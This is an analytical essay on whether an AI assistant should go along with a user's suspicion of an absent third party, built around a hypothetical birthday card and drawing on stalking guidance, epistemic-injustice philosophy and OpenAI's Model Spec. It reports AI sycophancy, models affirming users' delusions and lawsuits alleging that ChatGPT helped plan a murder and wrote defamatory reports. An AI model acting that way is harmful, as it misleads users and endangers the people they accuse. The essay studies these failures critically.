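# Should an AI assistant defer to a user's suspicion when the visible evidence looks harmless?

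## A suspicion, a harmless-looking message and what an assistant can see

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help with code and tax forms, and also for help with other people. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a familiar example, in which someone copies a text message into ChatGPT and asks what the sender meant. Sometimes the user already thinks the sender is dangerous, while the message looks friendly to anyone else. It is hard to say how far the assistant should go along with the user, who may know a great deal that the assistant can't see, but may also be mistaken, unwell or lying.

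Suppose Dana shows an assistant a card from a former partner, Lee. It reads, "Happy birthday, hope the new place is lovely." Dana says the card is a threat, because Dana never told Lee about the move.

Without that last fact, the card would simply be kind. But Dana kept the move quiet, so the card shows that Lee has learned of it, however the card is read. A mutual friend may have mentioned the move, or Lee may have gone looking for the information.

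Some threats do look harmless. The Stalking Prevention, Awareness, and Resource Center (SPARC), an American organisation, describes nearly the same case in its *LE Agency Guide* for police. A victim who has quietly moved to escape a stalker receives a surprise delivery of flowers, and realises that the stalker has found the new address. Other threats depend on a meaning that only the stalker and the victim know. SPARC's *Listening for Stalking Disclosures in Mental Health Settings* (2026) gives the example of a bouquet of roses from a stalker who once promised to bring roses to the victim's funeral. It also describes Liam, an illustrative client who dreads a fire that would kill his pets and keeps coming home to a candle that his former partner has lit. SPARC warns that the fear "may seem irrational" to someone who doesn't know the history, and some stalkers want this because it discredits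 the victim.

In a real case from August 2025, a man in prison in Ireland sent an anniversary card to his ex-wife, who had a protection order against him. According to the Irish Examiner's *Cork prisoner who sent greeting card to ex-wife breached protection order*, his solicitor told the court there was nothing sinister in it, but the woman said it had frightened her. He had eight previous convictions for breaching a domestic order, and the following February he went to her house, banged on the door and shouted at her to open it. Someone who saw only the card would probably have agreed with the solicitor.

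From here on, *surface evidence* means what the assistant can observe for itself: the message, picture or conduct that the user shows or describes, without its history. Lee is the *person suspected*, the third party whom the user calls a threat and who takes no part in the conversation. Surface evidence often fits two explanations equally well. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), which examines how language models interpret other people's behaviour, requires the central event in each test account to support both a plausible benign explanation and a plausible negative one.

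### Three people who could send this account

Suppose the assistant receives Dana's message, word for word, from three different people.

In one version of the case, Dana fled a violent relationship with Lee. Lee may have hit Dana, or may have relied mostly on *coercive control*, a pattern of domination in a relationship made up of acts that may look harmless on their own, such as checking a phone, setting a curfew or objecting to a friend. The card then means that Lee is close again. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reported that a man moved from Edinburgh to Dunfermline without telling his former partner. She kept sending messages saying she missed and loved him, and one January night he found her on his doorstep. When he asked how she knew the address, she said she had seen it written down somewhere. So even an ordinary explanation of how Lee got Dana's address would not show that Lee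 means well.

In another version of the case, Dana has a persecutory delusion. A *persecutory belief* is a belief that others intend to harm you, and it is a delusion when it is unfounded and the person holds it despite strong contrary evidence. In this version, Lee is a decent former partner who heard about the move from a friend and wanted to be nice. A delusion like Dana's can endanger someone in Lee's position. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, and then helped her plan to murder him. These are one side's allegations. The Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police.

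In the remaining case, Dana is the abuser. Lee may have left, and Dana wants Lee's address or a well-written document that makes Lee look dangerous. The card may come from someone trying to keep the peace, or Dana may have written it. A woman who sued OpenAI in California in April 2026 alleges something similar. According to the summary of her complaint in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. If she is right, he was both deluded and abusive, so one person can fit more than one of these three cases.

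Some evidence suggests that the genuine victim can't be told from the others by how frightened they sound. Pathé, Mullen and Purcell (1999), in *Stalking*, compared twelve people who had falsely claimed to be victims of stalking with a hundred true victims, and the two groups reported similar levels of distress. Twelve is a small group, but the result is unsurprising for delusions at least, since a deluded person really is afraid.

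Of course, Dana may also have misread a kind card in the way that anybody might, with no illness or malice involved.

A user might say that a man who has walked past the house twice this week is planning a burglary, and then reveal that the only reason for thinking so is the man's ethnicity. The visible evidence is as harmless as Lee's card, but this user has no private history with the man that could turn an innocent walk into a warning. The assistant knows the user's entire reason, and it is a bad one. The suspicion is harder to judge when the user leaves the reason out. Then the assistant is told only that a suspicious man keeps walking past, and it can't tell whether the user saw him trying car doors or just disliked the look of him.

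### What the assistant has to go on

Dana's message is a *one-sided account*, a description of a conflict by only one of the people in it. The assistant doesn't have Lee's side or the history of the relationship. It also can't hear Lee's tone, so "lovely" might be Lee's ordinary word or an old sneer. It usually has no way to check anything, since it can't call the mutual friend or ask the police whether they know Lee.

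The assistant can ask Dana some useful questions, such as whether the card came directly to the new address or the post office forwarded it from the old one, and whether Lee has ever hurt Dana or turned up uninvited. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) tested models on judging other people's motives over several turns of conversation. Models often corrected a wrong reading when the user supplied evidence that directly contradicted it. In one case, a model thought a friend's behaviour was platonic until the user, answering its questions, revealed that the friend had deliberately sought out intimate moments. But the gains levelled off or reversed after a few turns. Every answer would also come from Dana, so the assistant would learn more but still hear only one side.

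An assistant may also have much more than a single message. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory feature can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though it does not retain every detail. So the assistant might have two years of Dana's remarks about Lee, which could describe repeated threats or include similar accusations against a landlord, a sister and a dentist. It might even have old emails from Lee, the closest it will get to hearing from Lee directly, but only those Dana kept.

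More context of this kind can also increase *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or of other people. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, treats sycophancy as a form of excessive deference that personal information can make worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, while a long run of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions lowered it slightly. This suggests that the increase came from the personal content rather than the length of the text. An assistant that knows Dana well may be better informed about Dana but also more inclined to take Dana's side against Lee.

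Dana can ask for much more than an opinion about a card, because assistants now have tools. In July 2026 OpenAI released an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that works across a user's apps, files and browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes scheduled tasks that "monitor for changes over time". By late September the company had announced agents that persist between tasks and have their own virtual computers (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*).

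### Belief, speech and action

"Deferring to Dana" could mean several things, and separating them makes much of the disagreement over these cases easier to follow. *Deference in belief* is treating the suspicion as true, where "belief" means only the assumption on which the assistant bases its reply. *Deference in speech* is telling the user that the suspicion is true. *Deference in action* is doing what would be right if it were true.

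An assistant can do the last without the other two. It can help Dana think about locks, work out who passed on the news of the move, and decide whom to call if Lee appears, all without saying or assuming that Lee is dangerous. These steps take little effort, so they are worth taking if there is a fair chance that Dana is right.

An assistant can also claim more than it believes. If it tells Dana "you're right, this is a threat" because Dana plainly wants to hear it, the assistant is being sycophantic, even if Dana is right about Lee.

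What an assistant says and what it does can conflict even within one reply. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave seven language models a scripted request in nine languages. In it, a woman has refused to let her boyfriend see her location at all times, and now she wants help with a letter that apologises, takes the blame and promises to comply. Gemini 3.5 Flash, answering in English, called the boyfriend's argument "a form of manipulation" and then drafted a letter in which she agrees to turn location sharing on. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always refused to draft the letter. The other five models did more to recognise the woman's situation in French, Spanish, Catalan and Russian than in English, by naming the control, countering her self-blame or affirming that the choice was hers. Yet in several European languages they refused the letter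 less often than in English. Unlike Dana, this woman suspects nobody, so her case gives no direct guidance on what to do about Lee, but it does show that we can't infer what an assistant will do from what it says.

One objection to this separation is that advice still implies a verdict. Yuan and colleagues put 24 ambiguous situations to three models and found that 63 of the 72 replies recommended actions that presupposed one reading of the situation. When asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini hedged and then recommended a gentle conversation, which treats the unpaid debt as an awkward lapse. The models date from March 2025 and a single author did the coding, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. Advice can still presuppose a reading, though. Suggesting a thank-you note assumes that Lee is harmless, and urging Dana to leave tonight assumes the opposite.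 An assistant can avoid this by looking for steps that make sense on both readings, such as finding out who told Lee about the move, which Dana wanted kept private.

### What Dana might ask for

Deference in action also depends on which action Dana wants. Seven requests will come up again, and they carry very different risks.

- *Interpret the card.* The assistant may settle a question that the evidence leaves open.
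- *Plan for safety.* This asks almost nothing of Lee, though it could feed a delusion.
- *Keep a log of incidents.* SPARC offers victims a form for this in ten languages. A deluded person can fill the same form with coincidences.
- *Draft a court petition*, for instance for a protection order. A judge will examine the claims, but the assistant's fluent prose may make a weak case look strong.
- *Warn Lee's employer.* Lee could lose a job over a birthday card. This is also a known way to torment someone: Heylin (2026), in *Cork man harassed woman by sending 33 mails to her boss*, reports a case from the Irish courts.
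- *Find Lee's address.* A Dana who fled might need it for court papers. An abusive Dana might go there.
- *Let an agent monitor Lee's accounts.* This could make Dana the stalker, whoever began it.

The requests about Lee's address and accounts resemble what SPARC calls proxy stalking, where a stalker gets other people to watch, contact or harm the victim. One in three stalking victims say this has happened to them. Some of the helpers know what they are doing, but others are tricked, like a colleague who answers the phone at the victim's workplace and is asked when the victim's next shift starts. If Dana is stalking Lee, an assistant that looks up Lee's address for Dana is being tricked in the same way.

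### Four views and where they part

One view is that the assistant should trust the user, because Dana knows Lee and the assistant doesn't. Another is that it should judge the evidence independently and tell Dana when the card doesn't support the suspicion. A third view draws on *threat assessment*, in which professionals judge from a person's behaviour and circumstances whether they are moving towards violence, and manage the risk. On this view, Dana's fear is a reason to ask questions and reduce danger before anyone decides whether Lee is guilty. The last view is that, because many people will send the same account, the assistant should follow the single rule of response that works best across all of them. Content moderators already need one rule for many cases when they handle a *report*, a user's notice to a platform or an authority that a person or a piece of content is harmful.

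People who hold these views differ partly over values, such as how much a wrong done to Lee should count against a danger to Dana, and partly over matters of fact. Trusting the user looks better if sound suspicions have a high *base rate*, meaning how common they are in a group before anything is known about the particular case. Independent judgement is only worth having if an assistant can tell a sound suspicion from an unsound one from a conversation. If it can't, the case for one rule is stronger. The effects of agreement and doubt on the user also matter, since a victim whom nobody believes may stop asking for help and a deluded person may get worse if others agree with them. The approach borrowed from threat assessment depends on having enough kinds of help that protect Dana without exposing Lee.

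## The case for trusting the user

The main reason to trust the user is what Dana knows about Lee. People who work with victims of stalking and abuse have many examples of how much such knowledge can matter.

### What Dana may know about Lee

In a training exercise in SPARC's *Stalking on Campus Handouts* (2021), trainees have to think of a reason why a caller would panic about a cup of coffee. The answer is that she recently moved away from an ex-girlfriend who had threatened and physically abused her, and that morning she found the cup in her car with her ex's pet name for her on it. *Fear of a Coffee Cup*, from the New Jersey domestic violence service JBWS, tells a version in which the car was locked and the coffee was still warm. So the stalker knows where she lives, was there very recently and can get into her car.

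Sometimes the way a message arrives is stranger than its wording. Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) describes a man whose former partner had blocked his number, blocked him on social media and moved house. He still had her bank details, so he sent her a few hundred tiny payments with abuse in the description field, for about $2.38 in total. Other senders wrote messages that would pass for affection, such as "you looked beautiful in your purple jumper at the train station this morning". In the Australian Banking Association's *Anna Bligh speaking to ABC Sydney Drive about financial abuse*, the association's chief executive gives "I found your new address" as another example. In 2020 Commonwealth Bank counted more than 8,000 customers who had received several small deposits with potentially abusive messages within three months, and people of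 all genders sent and received them.

An assistant could probably see what was wrong with the purple jumper if it knew that the sender was a blocked ex-partner. Other signals mean nothing to an outsider. Wiener (2024), in *Defining Coercive Control in Law*, reports a case from a domestic violence adviser whose client was nearly killed on her honeymoon when her husband strangled her with a bathroom towel. He was not violent again in the next six years, but whenever there was tension between them he laid a towel on the table, and she gave in. Wiener argues that one attack can make every later threat credible, so the abuser only has to remind the victim of it. The research draws on interviews and focus groups with survivors and their advisers, so it shows that such signals exist but not how common they are. A photograph of the towel would not show a stranger the danger, so the wife's word is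 the only evidence of it. Platforms that give special weight to reports from a message's target rely on the same idea.

The killing of Alice Ruggles shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Reed and Lindridge (2018) reconstruct the case in *Domestic Homicide Review*. Ruggles, 24, lived in Gateshead in north-east England. She had left a soldier, who then hacked her accounts and bombarded her with messages. On 30 September 2016 he knocked on her bedroom window at night, left flowers and chocolates on the sill and backed away with his hands raised. In a voicemail soon afterwards he told her five times that he didn't want to kill her. She called the police, and his army superiors warned him to leave her alone. On 7 October she received a letter from him apologising and promising never to contact her again. When a police call handler asked whether the letter was threatening, she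 said no, but added that he had made that promise many times and never seemed to stop. An officer logged the letter as "harassment without fear". Five days later the man broke into her flat and murdered her.

Ruggles knew about the long run of broken promises, which was the evidence that mattered. But when someone asked her for a verdict on the letter, she gave a reassuring one. This suggests that an assistant should give more weight to what Dana reports than to what Dana concludes, whether Dana sees danger or not. It is also a good reason to ask about the history even when a user plays down the danger.

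The soldier had a private history with Ruggles too. He told his superiors that she physically abused him and alternated between warmth and coldness, and he told a friend that she was trying to get him arrested. If he had typed this into an assistant, he would have been the user with inside knowledge and a suspicion, and Ruggles would have been the absent party. Honest and dishonest users alike know more than the assistant does, and either can sincerely misread what they know. How well victims judge their own danger is an empirical question that this argument can't settle.

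### When doubting someone is a wrong

Suppose the assistant doubts Dana and happens to be right. It might still have wronged Dana, depending on why it doubted.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the standard account of this wrong in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). The opening chapter, *Testimonial Injustice*, begins with a case very like Dana's. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that the charming Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The dead man's father brushes her off by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He means well and thinks he is helping an upset young woman to be objective.

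Fricker argues, roughly, that listeners should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A speaker who gets less than this suffers a *credibility deficit*. Some deficits are innocent. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up a colleague, wrongly concludes that he is a medic, and discounts his views on ethics. This is bad luck, or only a stupid mistake if the philosopher searched carelessly. A deficit becomes *testimonial injustice* when prejudice causes it. The central case is prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as race, sex or class, because it affects a person at work, at school and in court as well as in conversation. Testimonial injustice may deprive the listener of knowledge, and it insults the speaker's standing as someone who can know things.

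On this definition, a machine that doubted everyone equally would do nobody a testimonial injustice because it wouldn't be prejudiced, though it might be useless to Dana. There are a few arguments against this conclusion, some stronger than others.

The simplest objection is that AI assistants don't discount what users say out of prejudice. According to the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project (2024), proving a single case requires showing that the listener is prejudiced, that they believed the speaker less than they should have, and that the prejudice was the cause. Dana could hardly prove any of this from one chat. Researchers can get further because they can send a model the same report many times and change only the description of the person making it.

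*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a guessing game. Someone draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour, and the model has to work out which urn it came from. Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, against 30% in the blue urn, and reporters tell the truth 80% of the time. The reporter then says "red" 62% of the time when the chip comes from the red urn (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 38% of the time when it comes from the blue one. If both urns were equally likely at the start, a report of "red" should raise the probability of the red urn to 62%. A model that treats the reporter as no better than a coin toss stays at 50%.

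Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to estimate the reporter's reliability for themselves. They discarded the report in 13% of sessions when the reporter wasn't described, 17% when he was a white schoolboy, and 77% when he was a Black schoolboy. The models didn't seem to think that Black reporters lie, since they trusted them slightly more than white reporters when they assessed them at all. They mostly explained discarding the reports as impartiality, as if ignoring what someone said were the way to avoid judging them by race. In *Think Interview*, a later interview, Fricker and Law discuss a closely matching, extreme form of testimonial injustice, in which a speaker gets no credibility because the listener never makes a judgement.

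The urn game differs greatly from the birthday card case, and nobody in it is afraid, but it does test what happens when a model doubts everyone equally. When Arnold and colleagues told a model that descriptions of the reporter were irrelevant, it discarded most reports, including those from people it knew nothing about. This is fairer in one sense, but it wastes most of the information. An assistant that did the same to every unverifiable suspicion would ignore Dana's remark that Lee was never told about the move, which is the only thing that makes the card worth discussing. Feedback did help, and the racial gap in trust nearly vanished in four of five set-ups over twelve rounds in which the models learned whether each report had been true. An assistant rarely gets such feedback, because it seldom finds out whether someone like Lee was dangerous.

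Applying the same doubt to every user can also disadvantage some of them. If an assistant requires documents before it takes a fear seriously, a user with a police file will do better than the woman with the towel. Fricker has a separate term, *hermeneutical injustice*, for one version of this problem, in which people can't make an experience understood because their group has had too little say in shaping shared concepts. A victim of coercive control might have faced this when talking to a police officer who had never heard of the idea. The complaint seems weaker against current models, which were trained on a great deal of writing about coercive control and can often identify it.

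Some philosophers think testimonial injustice doesn't require a listener who is at fault, so their view could apply to an AI whether or not an AI can be at fault. *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* argues that wider social structures can make a blameless listener's response unjust. Crawford, in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, argues that the wrong lies in discounting a speaker's word in a way the listener couldn't justify to them. An assistant that doubted Dana because "people like you exaggerate" would fail Crawford's test, but "I can't check this, and I haven't heard from Lee" seems to pass, since Dana could accept it as a reason for caution regardless of who Dana is.

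So this argument doesn't show that an assistant should trust the user. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, describes a real injustice. A hospital discharged a patient, Kathryn, who was still unwell, because software had given her a high score for the risk of misusing opioids. She knew she had never misused them, but her word counted for nothing against the score. Yet Pozzi adds that doctors needn't take what patients tell them at face value, provided they have good reasons for doubt. Likewise, an assistant must not doubt Dana for bad reasons, but having heard only one side of the story isn't a bad reason.

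### What disbelief does to victims

A bad reaction may hurt a victim whether or not prejudice was behind it. *An Attempt to Conceptualize the Phenomenon of Stigma toward Intimate Partner Violence*, a systematic review, includes a study by Woerner, Wyatt and Sullivan (2019) of the reactions 173 people received when they disclosed violence by a partner. Of the three groups in the study, the one that received many negative reactions and few positive ones had the most severe depression and post-traumatic stress. The other two groups, one that received many positive reactions and few negative ones and one that received few of either, did about equally well.

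If that last result holds up, avoiding hostility matters more for an assistant than supplying warmth. *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* reports a similar pattern in earlier research. Negative reactions are associated with more distress, while some studies find that positive reactions reduce symptoms and others find no effect.

Negative reactions to a disclosure can include more than disbelief. *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support* covers the first six months after a sexual assault. Between a fifth and a third of the victims reported reactions that the researchers call "turning against", and about a third said people had treated them differently in a bad way. But the most common negative reactions were trying to take control, getting excessively angry and telling the victim to get on with her life. A listener who completely believed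 the victim might still do the first two. An assistant that tells Dana to move out tonight and starts drafting letters to Lee's employer could be making the same mistake.

These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since people in a worse state may provoke worse reactions or remember them more. The participants reported abuse or assault that had happened, so the studies don't show how doubt affects someone whose fear is unfounded. None of them isolates the effect of the reply a cautious assistant would give, which would neither reject the user's suspicion nor confirm it.

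Evidence on whether disbelief stops people from seeking help is thinner. *Disclosure of Sexual Victimization* notes that victims often tell someone close to them before they approach a professional, and cites an argument that the first person told affects the victim's wellbeing more than everyone told later. If that first listener is now sometimes a chatbot, its reply could matter a good deal. Ruggles's case is mixed evidence. After the second police contact she told her family she felt "completely fobbed off" and asked what the point was. But three days later she emailed the officer who had taken her seriously, who was off work and read the email the day after she died.

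### If a missed threat can kill

An advocate might accept all these qualifications and still say that wrongly doubting Dana would be a much worse mistake, because it could lead to Dana's death, while wrongly trusting Dana would cause Lee some embarrassment.

The figures behind this worry are alarming but easy to misread. In *Stalking Risks Are Being Fatally Ignored*, Daynes cites a study by the criminologist Jane Monckton Smith that found stalking behaviours in 94% of more than 350 killings of women. Because the study's figure covers only cases that ended in a killing, we can learn very little from it about how often stalking leads to one. In *What Is Stalking*, SPARC's director says the risk that an abusive partner kills the victim is three times higher when there is also stalking. That is a large increase, but we would need to know the risk without stalking to say how likely a killing is.

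False accusations can do grave harm too. Fricker's main example of testimonial injustice is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a jury believes the accuser and convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of a rape that never happened. He is shot dead before he can appeal. Fricker treats the novel as true to its time. In Dana's case, Lee also risks more than embarrassment. If Dana is deluded or abusive, Lee may be the one whose life is in danger.

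The unequal-stakes argument still holds in a narrower form. Let *p* be the chance that Lee is a threat, *B* the harm a step would prevent if Lee is a threat, and *C* the harm it would do if Lee is not. The step is worth taking when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the step would prevent fifty times as much harm as it risks, it is worth taking when *p* is above about 2%. If the two harms are equal, *p* must be above 50%.

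The relevant harm is the harm that the step would prevent, which may be much less than the harm Lee could do. A new lock might stop a break-in and doesn't hurt Lee, so Dana should probably have one even if the suspicion is unlikely to be right (though this is less clear if Dana may be deluded). Writing to Lee's employer would hurt Lee and do little to stop a violent person, so the fact that violent people sometimes kill doesn't justify it.

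High stakes also don't make a suspicion more likely to be true. If there is a 2% chance that Lee is coming, it may be sensible to change the lock, but it would still be false to tell Dana that he is coming. So the argument supports acting on a user's suspicion when the action is protective and has little downside, but it doesn't support believing the suspicion or saying it is true.

### What advocates mean by believing someone

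SPARC's *Identifying Stalking on Law Enforcement Calls for Service* tells police to listen closely to victims "even if what they say sounds unbelievable", ask open-ended questions and write down everything the victim reports. Another SPARC guide tells responders to ask why a particular act is frightening. An officer can do all of this without deciding whether the stalker exists, so these advocates are asking for less than the slogan "believe victims" might suggest.

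Guidance for friends and supporters goes a little further. Dawson Community College suggests replies like "that sounds scary", and advises supporters to thank the victim for confiding in them and help the victim think through options, which may include doing nothing. These responses fit Dana's situation well, and none of them depends on Lee being dangerous. The college also suggests telling the victim that it wasn't right for the stalker to keep texting, which takes a side, but only on the facts as the victim has given them.

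For a support service, believing Dana usually means taking the fear seriously and helping on the assumption that the account may well be true. The service doesn't have to decide whether Lee is guilty, because the police can investigate and a court can hear from Lee before anyone punishes Lee. Lee still has that protection when an assistant helps Dana write a court petition, but not when Dana asks for Lee's address or wants an agent to watch Lee's accounts, because the assistant would then be acting against Lee on Dana's word alone.

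## The case for judging the evidence independently

Nobody speaks for Lee when Dana talks to an assistant. If Dana told a mutual friend the same story, the friend might point out that Lee sends birthday cards to everybody, or might remember a night when Lee smashed a window. The assistant has met neither of them, and Dana may not consult anyone else before acting.

People who favour independent judgement think the assistant should estimate for itself how likely the suspicion is to be true, and be honest with Dana about it. Dana's word is evidence, often the best available, but it doesn't settle the matter.

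One reason to judge the evidence independently is that assistants tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. In a study of how people ask Claude for guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation* (Luthra, 2026) reports small tests in which models correctly criticised a delusional claim shown on its own but affirmed it when a simulated user made it in conversation. This tendency can do harm when a user's suspicion is unsound. A sycophantic assistant will agree with a deluded Dana or an abusive Dana as well as the Dana who fled, since all three can send the same message.

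### Hearing the other side

The other reason is fairness to Lee. An old legal principle, *audi alteram partem* (Latin for "hear the other side"), holds that nobody should suffer an adverse decision without a chance to know the accusation and answer it. In *John v Rees* (1970), a case about a dispute inside a local Labour party in Wales, the English judge Robert Megarry answered people who think a hearing wastes time when the answer is obvious. He wrote that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not" and of "inexplicable conduct which was fully explained". He added that people resent a decision against them when they had no chance to influence it.

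Lee's knowledge of the move could easily be of the second kind. Perhaps Dana's mother told Lee about it, and only the two of them know she did.

In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people who know they have heard only one side of a legal dispute allow for the side they haven't heard. In one dispute, a shop manager had a visiting union representative arrested. All the participants read the same background facts. Some then read one side's arguments, others read both sides', and everyone predicted how a jury would vote. The arguments added little that a reader couldn't have worked out from the background. Even so, people who had read only one side leaned towards it, and they were more confident than people who had read both, though generally less accurate. Asking them to consider how strong the other side's case was reduced the bias.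 The participants were human, so the result may not carry over to language models, but an assistant can easily try the same remedy by working out what Lee would say before it answers Dana.

It can't ask Lee directly, of course. If Dana fled, a message to Lee from Dana's assistant could be dangerous.

Courts also sometimes have to act on one person's account because it's too dangerous to hear the other side first. In England and Wales, section 45 of the Family Law Act 1996 lets a judge make a non-molestation order, which forbids someone to harass or threaten the applicant, before that person has been notified of the application. The judge must consider the risk of significant harm if the order waits. An applicant who comes to court alone has a duty to disclose facts that count against the application. The court must then give the other person a full hearing as soon as is just and convenient,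 and it can reverse its decision.

An assistant can imitate some of this. It can ask Dana how Lee might explain the card, admit that it has heard only one account, and be slower to help with steps that can't be undone. If Lee loses a job because of Dana's letter, a later hearing won't automatically restore it.

Still, an assistant isn't a court, and the principle applies to people who decide something against somebody. It has little force when Dana wants comfort or a new lock, since a friend can offer sympathy without first hearing Lee's side. It has much more force when Dana wants a letter to Lee's employer. A written verdict that Lee is dangerous falls somewhere in between, because it does nothing to Lee by itself, but Dana can forward it to anybody.

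### When the abuser tells the story first

A one-sided account is most misleading when the speaker has swapped the roles of victim and offender. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd named this pattern *DARVO* in 1997, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender". A person accused of abuse denies it, attacks the accuser's honesty or sanity, and claims to be the real victim. The soldier who murdered Alice Ruggles did something like this when he told his superiors that she physically abused him.

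In *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, Harsey and Freyd (2020) tested how the tactic affects observers. In the first experiment, with 316 university students, those who saw a perpetrator use DARVO found the victim less believable, more abusive and more responsible for the violence than other students did. They also judged the perpetrator less abusive and less responsible. In the second experiment, with 360 students, those who had learned about DARVO beforehand found the perpetrator less believable. The students were judging invented cases and had nothing at stake, but they had a victim's account to assess, whereas an assistant talking to an abusive Dana may hear nothing from Lee.

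Police and courts can get the roles wrong too. Queensland's Domestic and Family Violence Death Review and Advisory Board reported that, in just under half of the women's deaths it reviewed in 2016–17, the woman had at some point been the respondent to a protection order, meaning that a court or the police had treated her as the person someone else needed protection from. Some of these women may have been violent, and the figure doesn't show how often their partners had lied. But it suggests that investigators struggle to identify the main aggressor even when they can visit the house and question both people.

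Teaching assistants to spot DARVO wouldn't solve the problem, because a falsely accused person also denies the charge, doubts the accuser's honesty and feels like the victim. To tell DARVO from an honest denial, the assistant would need to know who did what, which it doesn't. An abusive Dana who has read about DARVO could even use the term to describe Lee's truthful denial. If the assistant treated every counter-accusation as a trick, it would believe whoever spoke first, which in a chat is always the user. The possibility of DARVO is therefore a good reason not to issue a verdict on Lee, but it doesn't suggest that Dana in particular is lying.

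### OpenAI's rule on ungrounded beliefs

OpenAI has published a rule for one kind of mistaken suspicion in its *Model Spec*, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 told the assistant to acknowledge a user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that could cause the user distress, and to try to recognise signs of delusions or mania (OpenAI, 2025). The rule had "root" authority, the highest level, so neither developers nor users could override it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this update extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. It also added a root-level section that discouraged language likely to isolate users from other people. That section could matter if Dana's suspicions spread from Lee to a sister and a landlord.

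OpenAI illustrated the rule with two examples about newscasters. In the first, a user says that TV newscasters can read the user's thoughts, but shows no sign of distress. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant acknowledges that the user seems to have noticed a strong link and mentions that minds sometimes find meaning in coincidences. It then asks whether there have been times when the newscasters didn't mention anything related to what the user was thinking. In the reply that breaks the rule, the assistant says that the belief "makes perfect sense" and asks whether it happens more with particular channels. Both replies are friendly, but the approved question invites the user to look for evidence against the belief, while the other only gathers more detail about it.

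In the second example, the user is getting stressed and wants help listing reasons why the newscasters may be targeting them. The approved reply expresses sympathy and says the assistant can't tell them why newscasters would single them out. It adds that such experiences can be a symptom some people notice under stress, suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives crisis numbers. The worst reply confirms the belief, invents hidden microphones and satellites, and urges the user to stay alert. OpenAI also includes the approved reply from the first example and marks it down for "minor issues" because it ignores the distress, so a good reply has to address the user's state as well as the belief.

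In the first approved reply, the assistant casts some doubt on the user's belief, and in the second it declines to give reasons to support it. It doesn't tell the user outright in either reply that the belief is false.

### Why Dana's case is harder

Newscasters can't read minds, so the assistant can reject the belief that one is reading the user's mind without knowing anything about the user. But some former partners do stalk people, and some of those send cards, so the assistant can't reject a suspicion about a former partner's card on general knowledge alone.

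This shows that "ungrounded" could mean either that nothing the assistant can see supports the belief, or that nothing the user knows supports it. Both readings give the same answer for the newscasters, but different answers for Dana. On the first reading, Dana's belief looks ungrounded until Dana mentions the secret move, and better grounded afterwards, even though nothing about Lee has changed. On the second, the assistant can't apply the rule until it has asked Dana some questions.

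Copying the approved replies would also go badly. If Dana fled from Lee and the assistant suggests that the fear may be a symptom of stress, Dana will probably take this to mean that the danger is imaginary. SPARC warns that some stalkers want their victims to get that message. Advice to stay alert is sensible for someone with a violent ex, though it could make a person who fears newscasters worse.

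The question in the first example works better with Dana. The assistant could ask whether anyone else has learned about the move without Dana telling them. If an aunt and an old colleague both know, the news has probably got around. If Lee is the only one, the card is more worrying. The answer could raise or lower the estimate, unlike the answer to a question about whether Dana might be overreacting.

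### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the Model Spec with a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company's release note, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on context, memory and human agency. The note doesn't mention ungrounded beliefs, so the rule and the newscaster examples described above should carry the date October 2025, though they may well remain in the new version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. An earlier revision, in August 2026,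 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". Dana's belief about Lee might count as an unsupported premise, at least at first.

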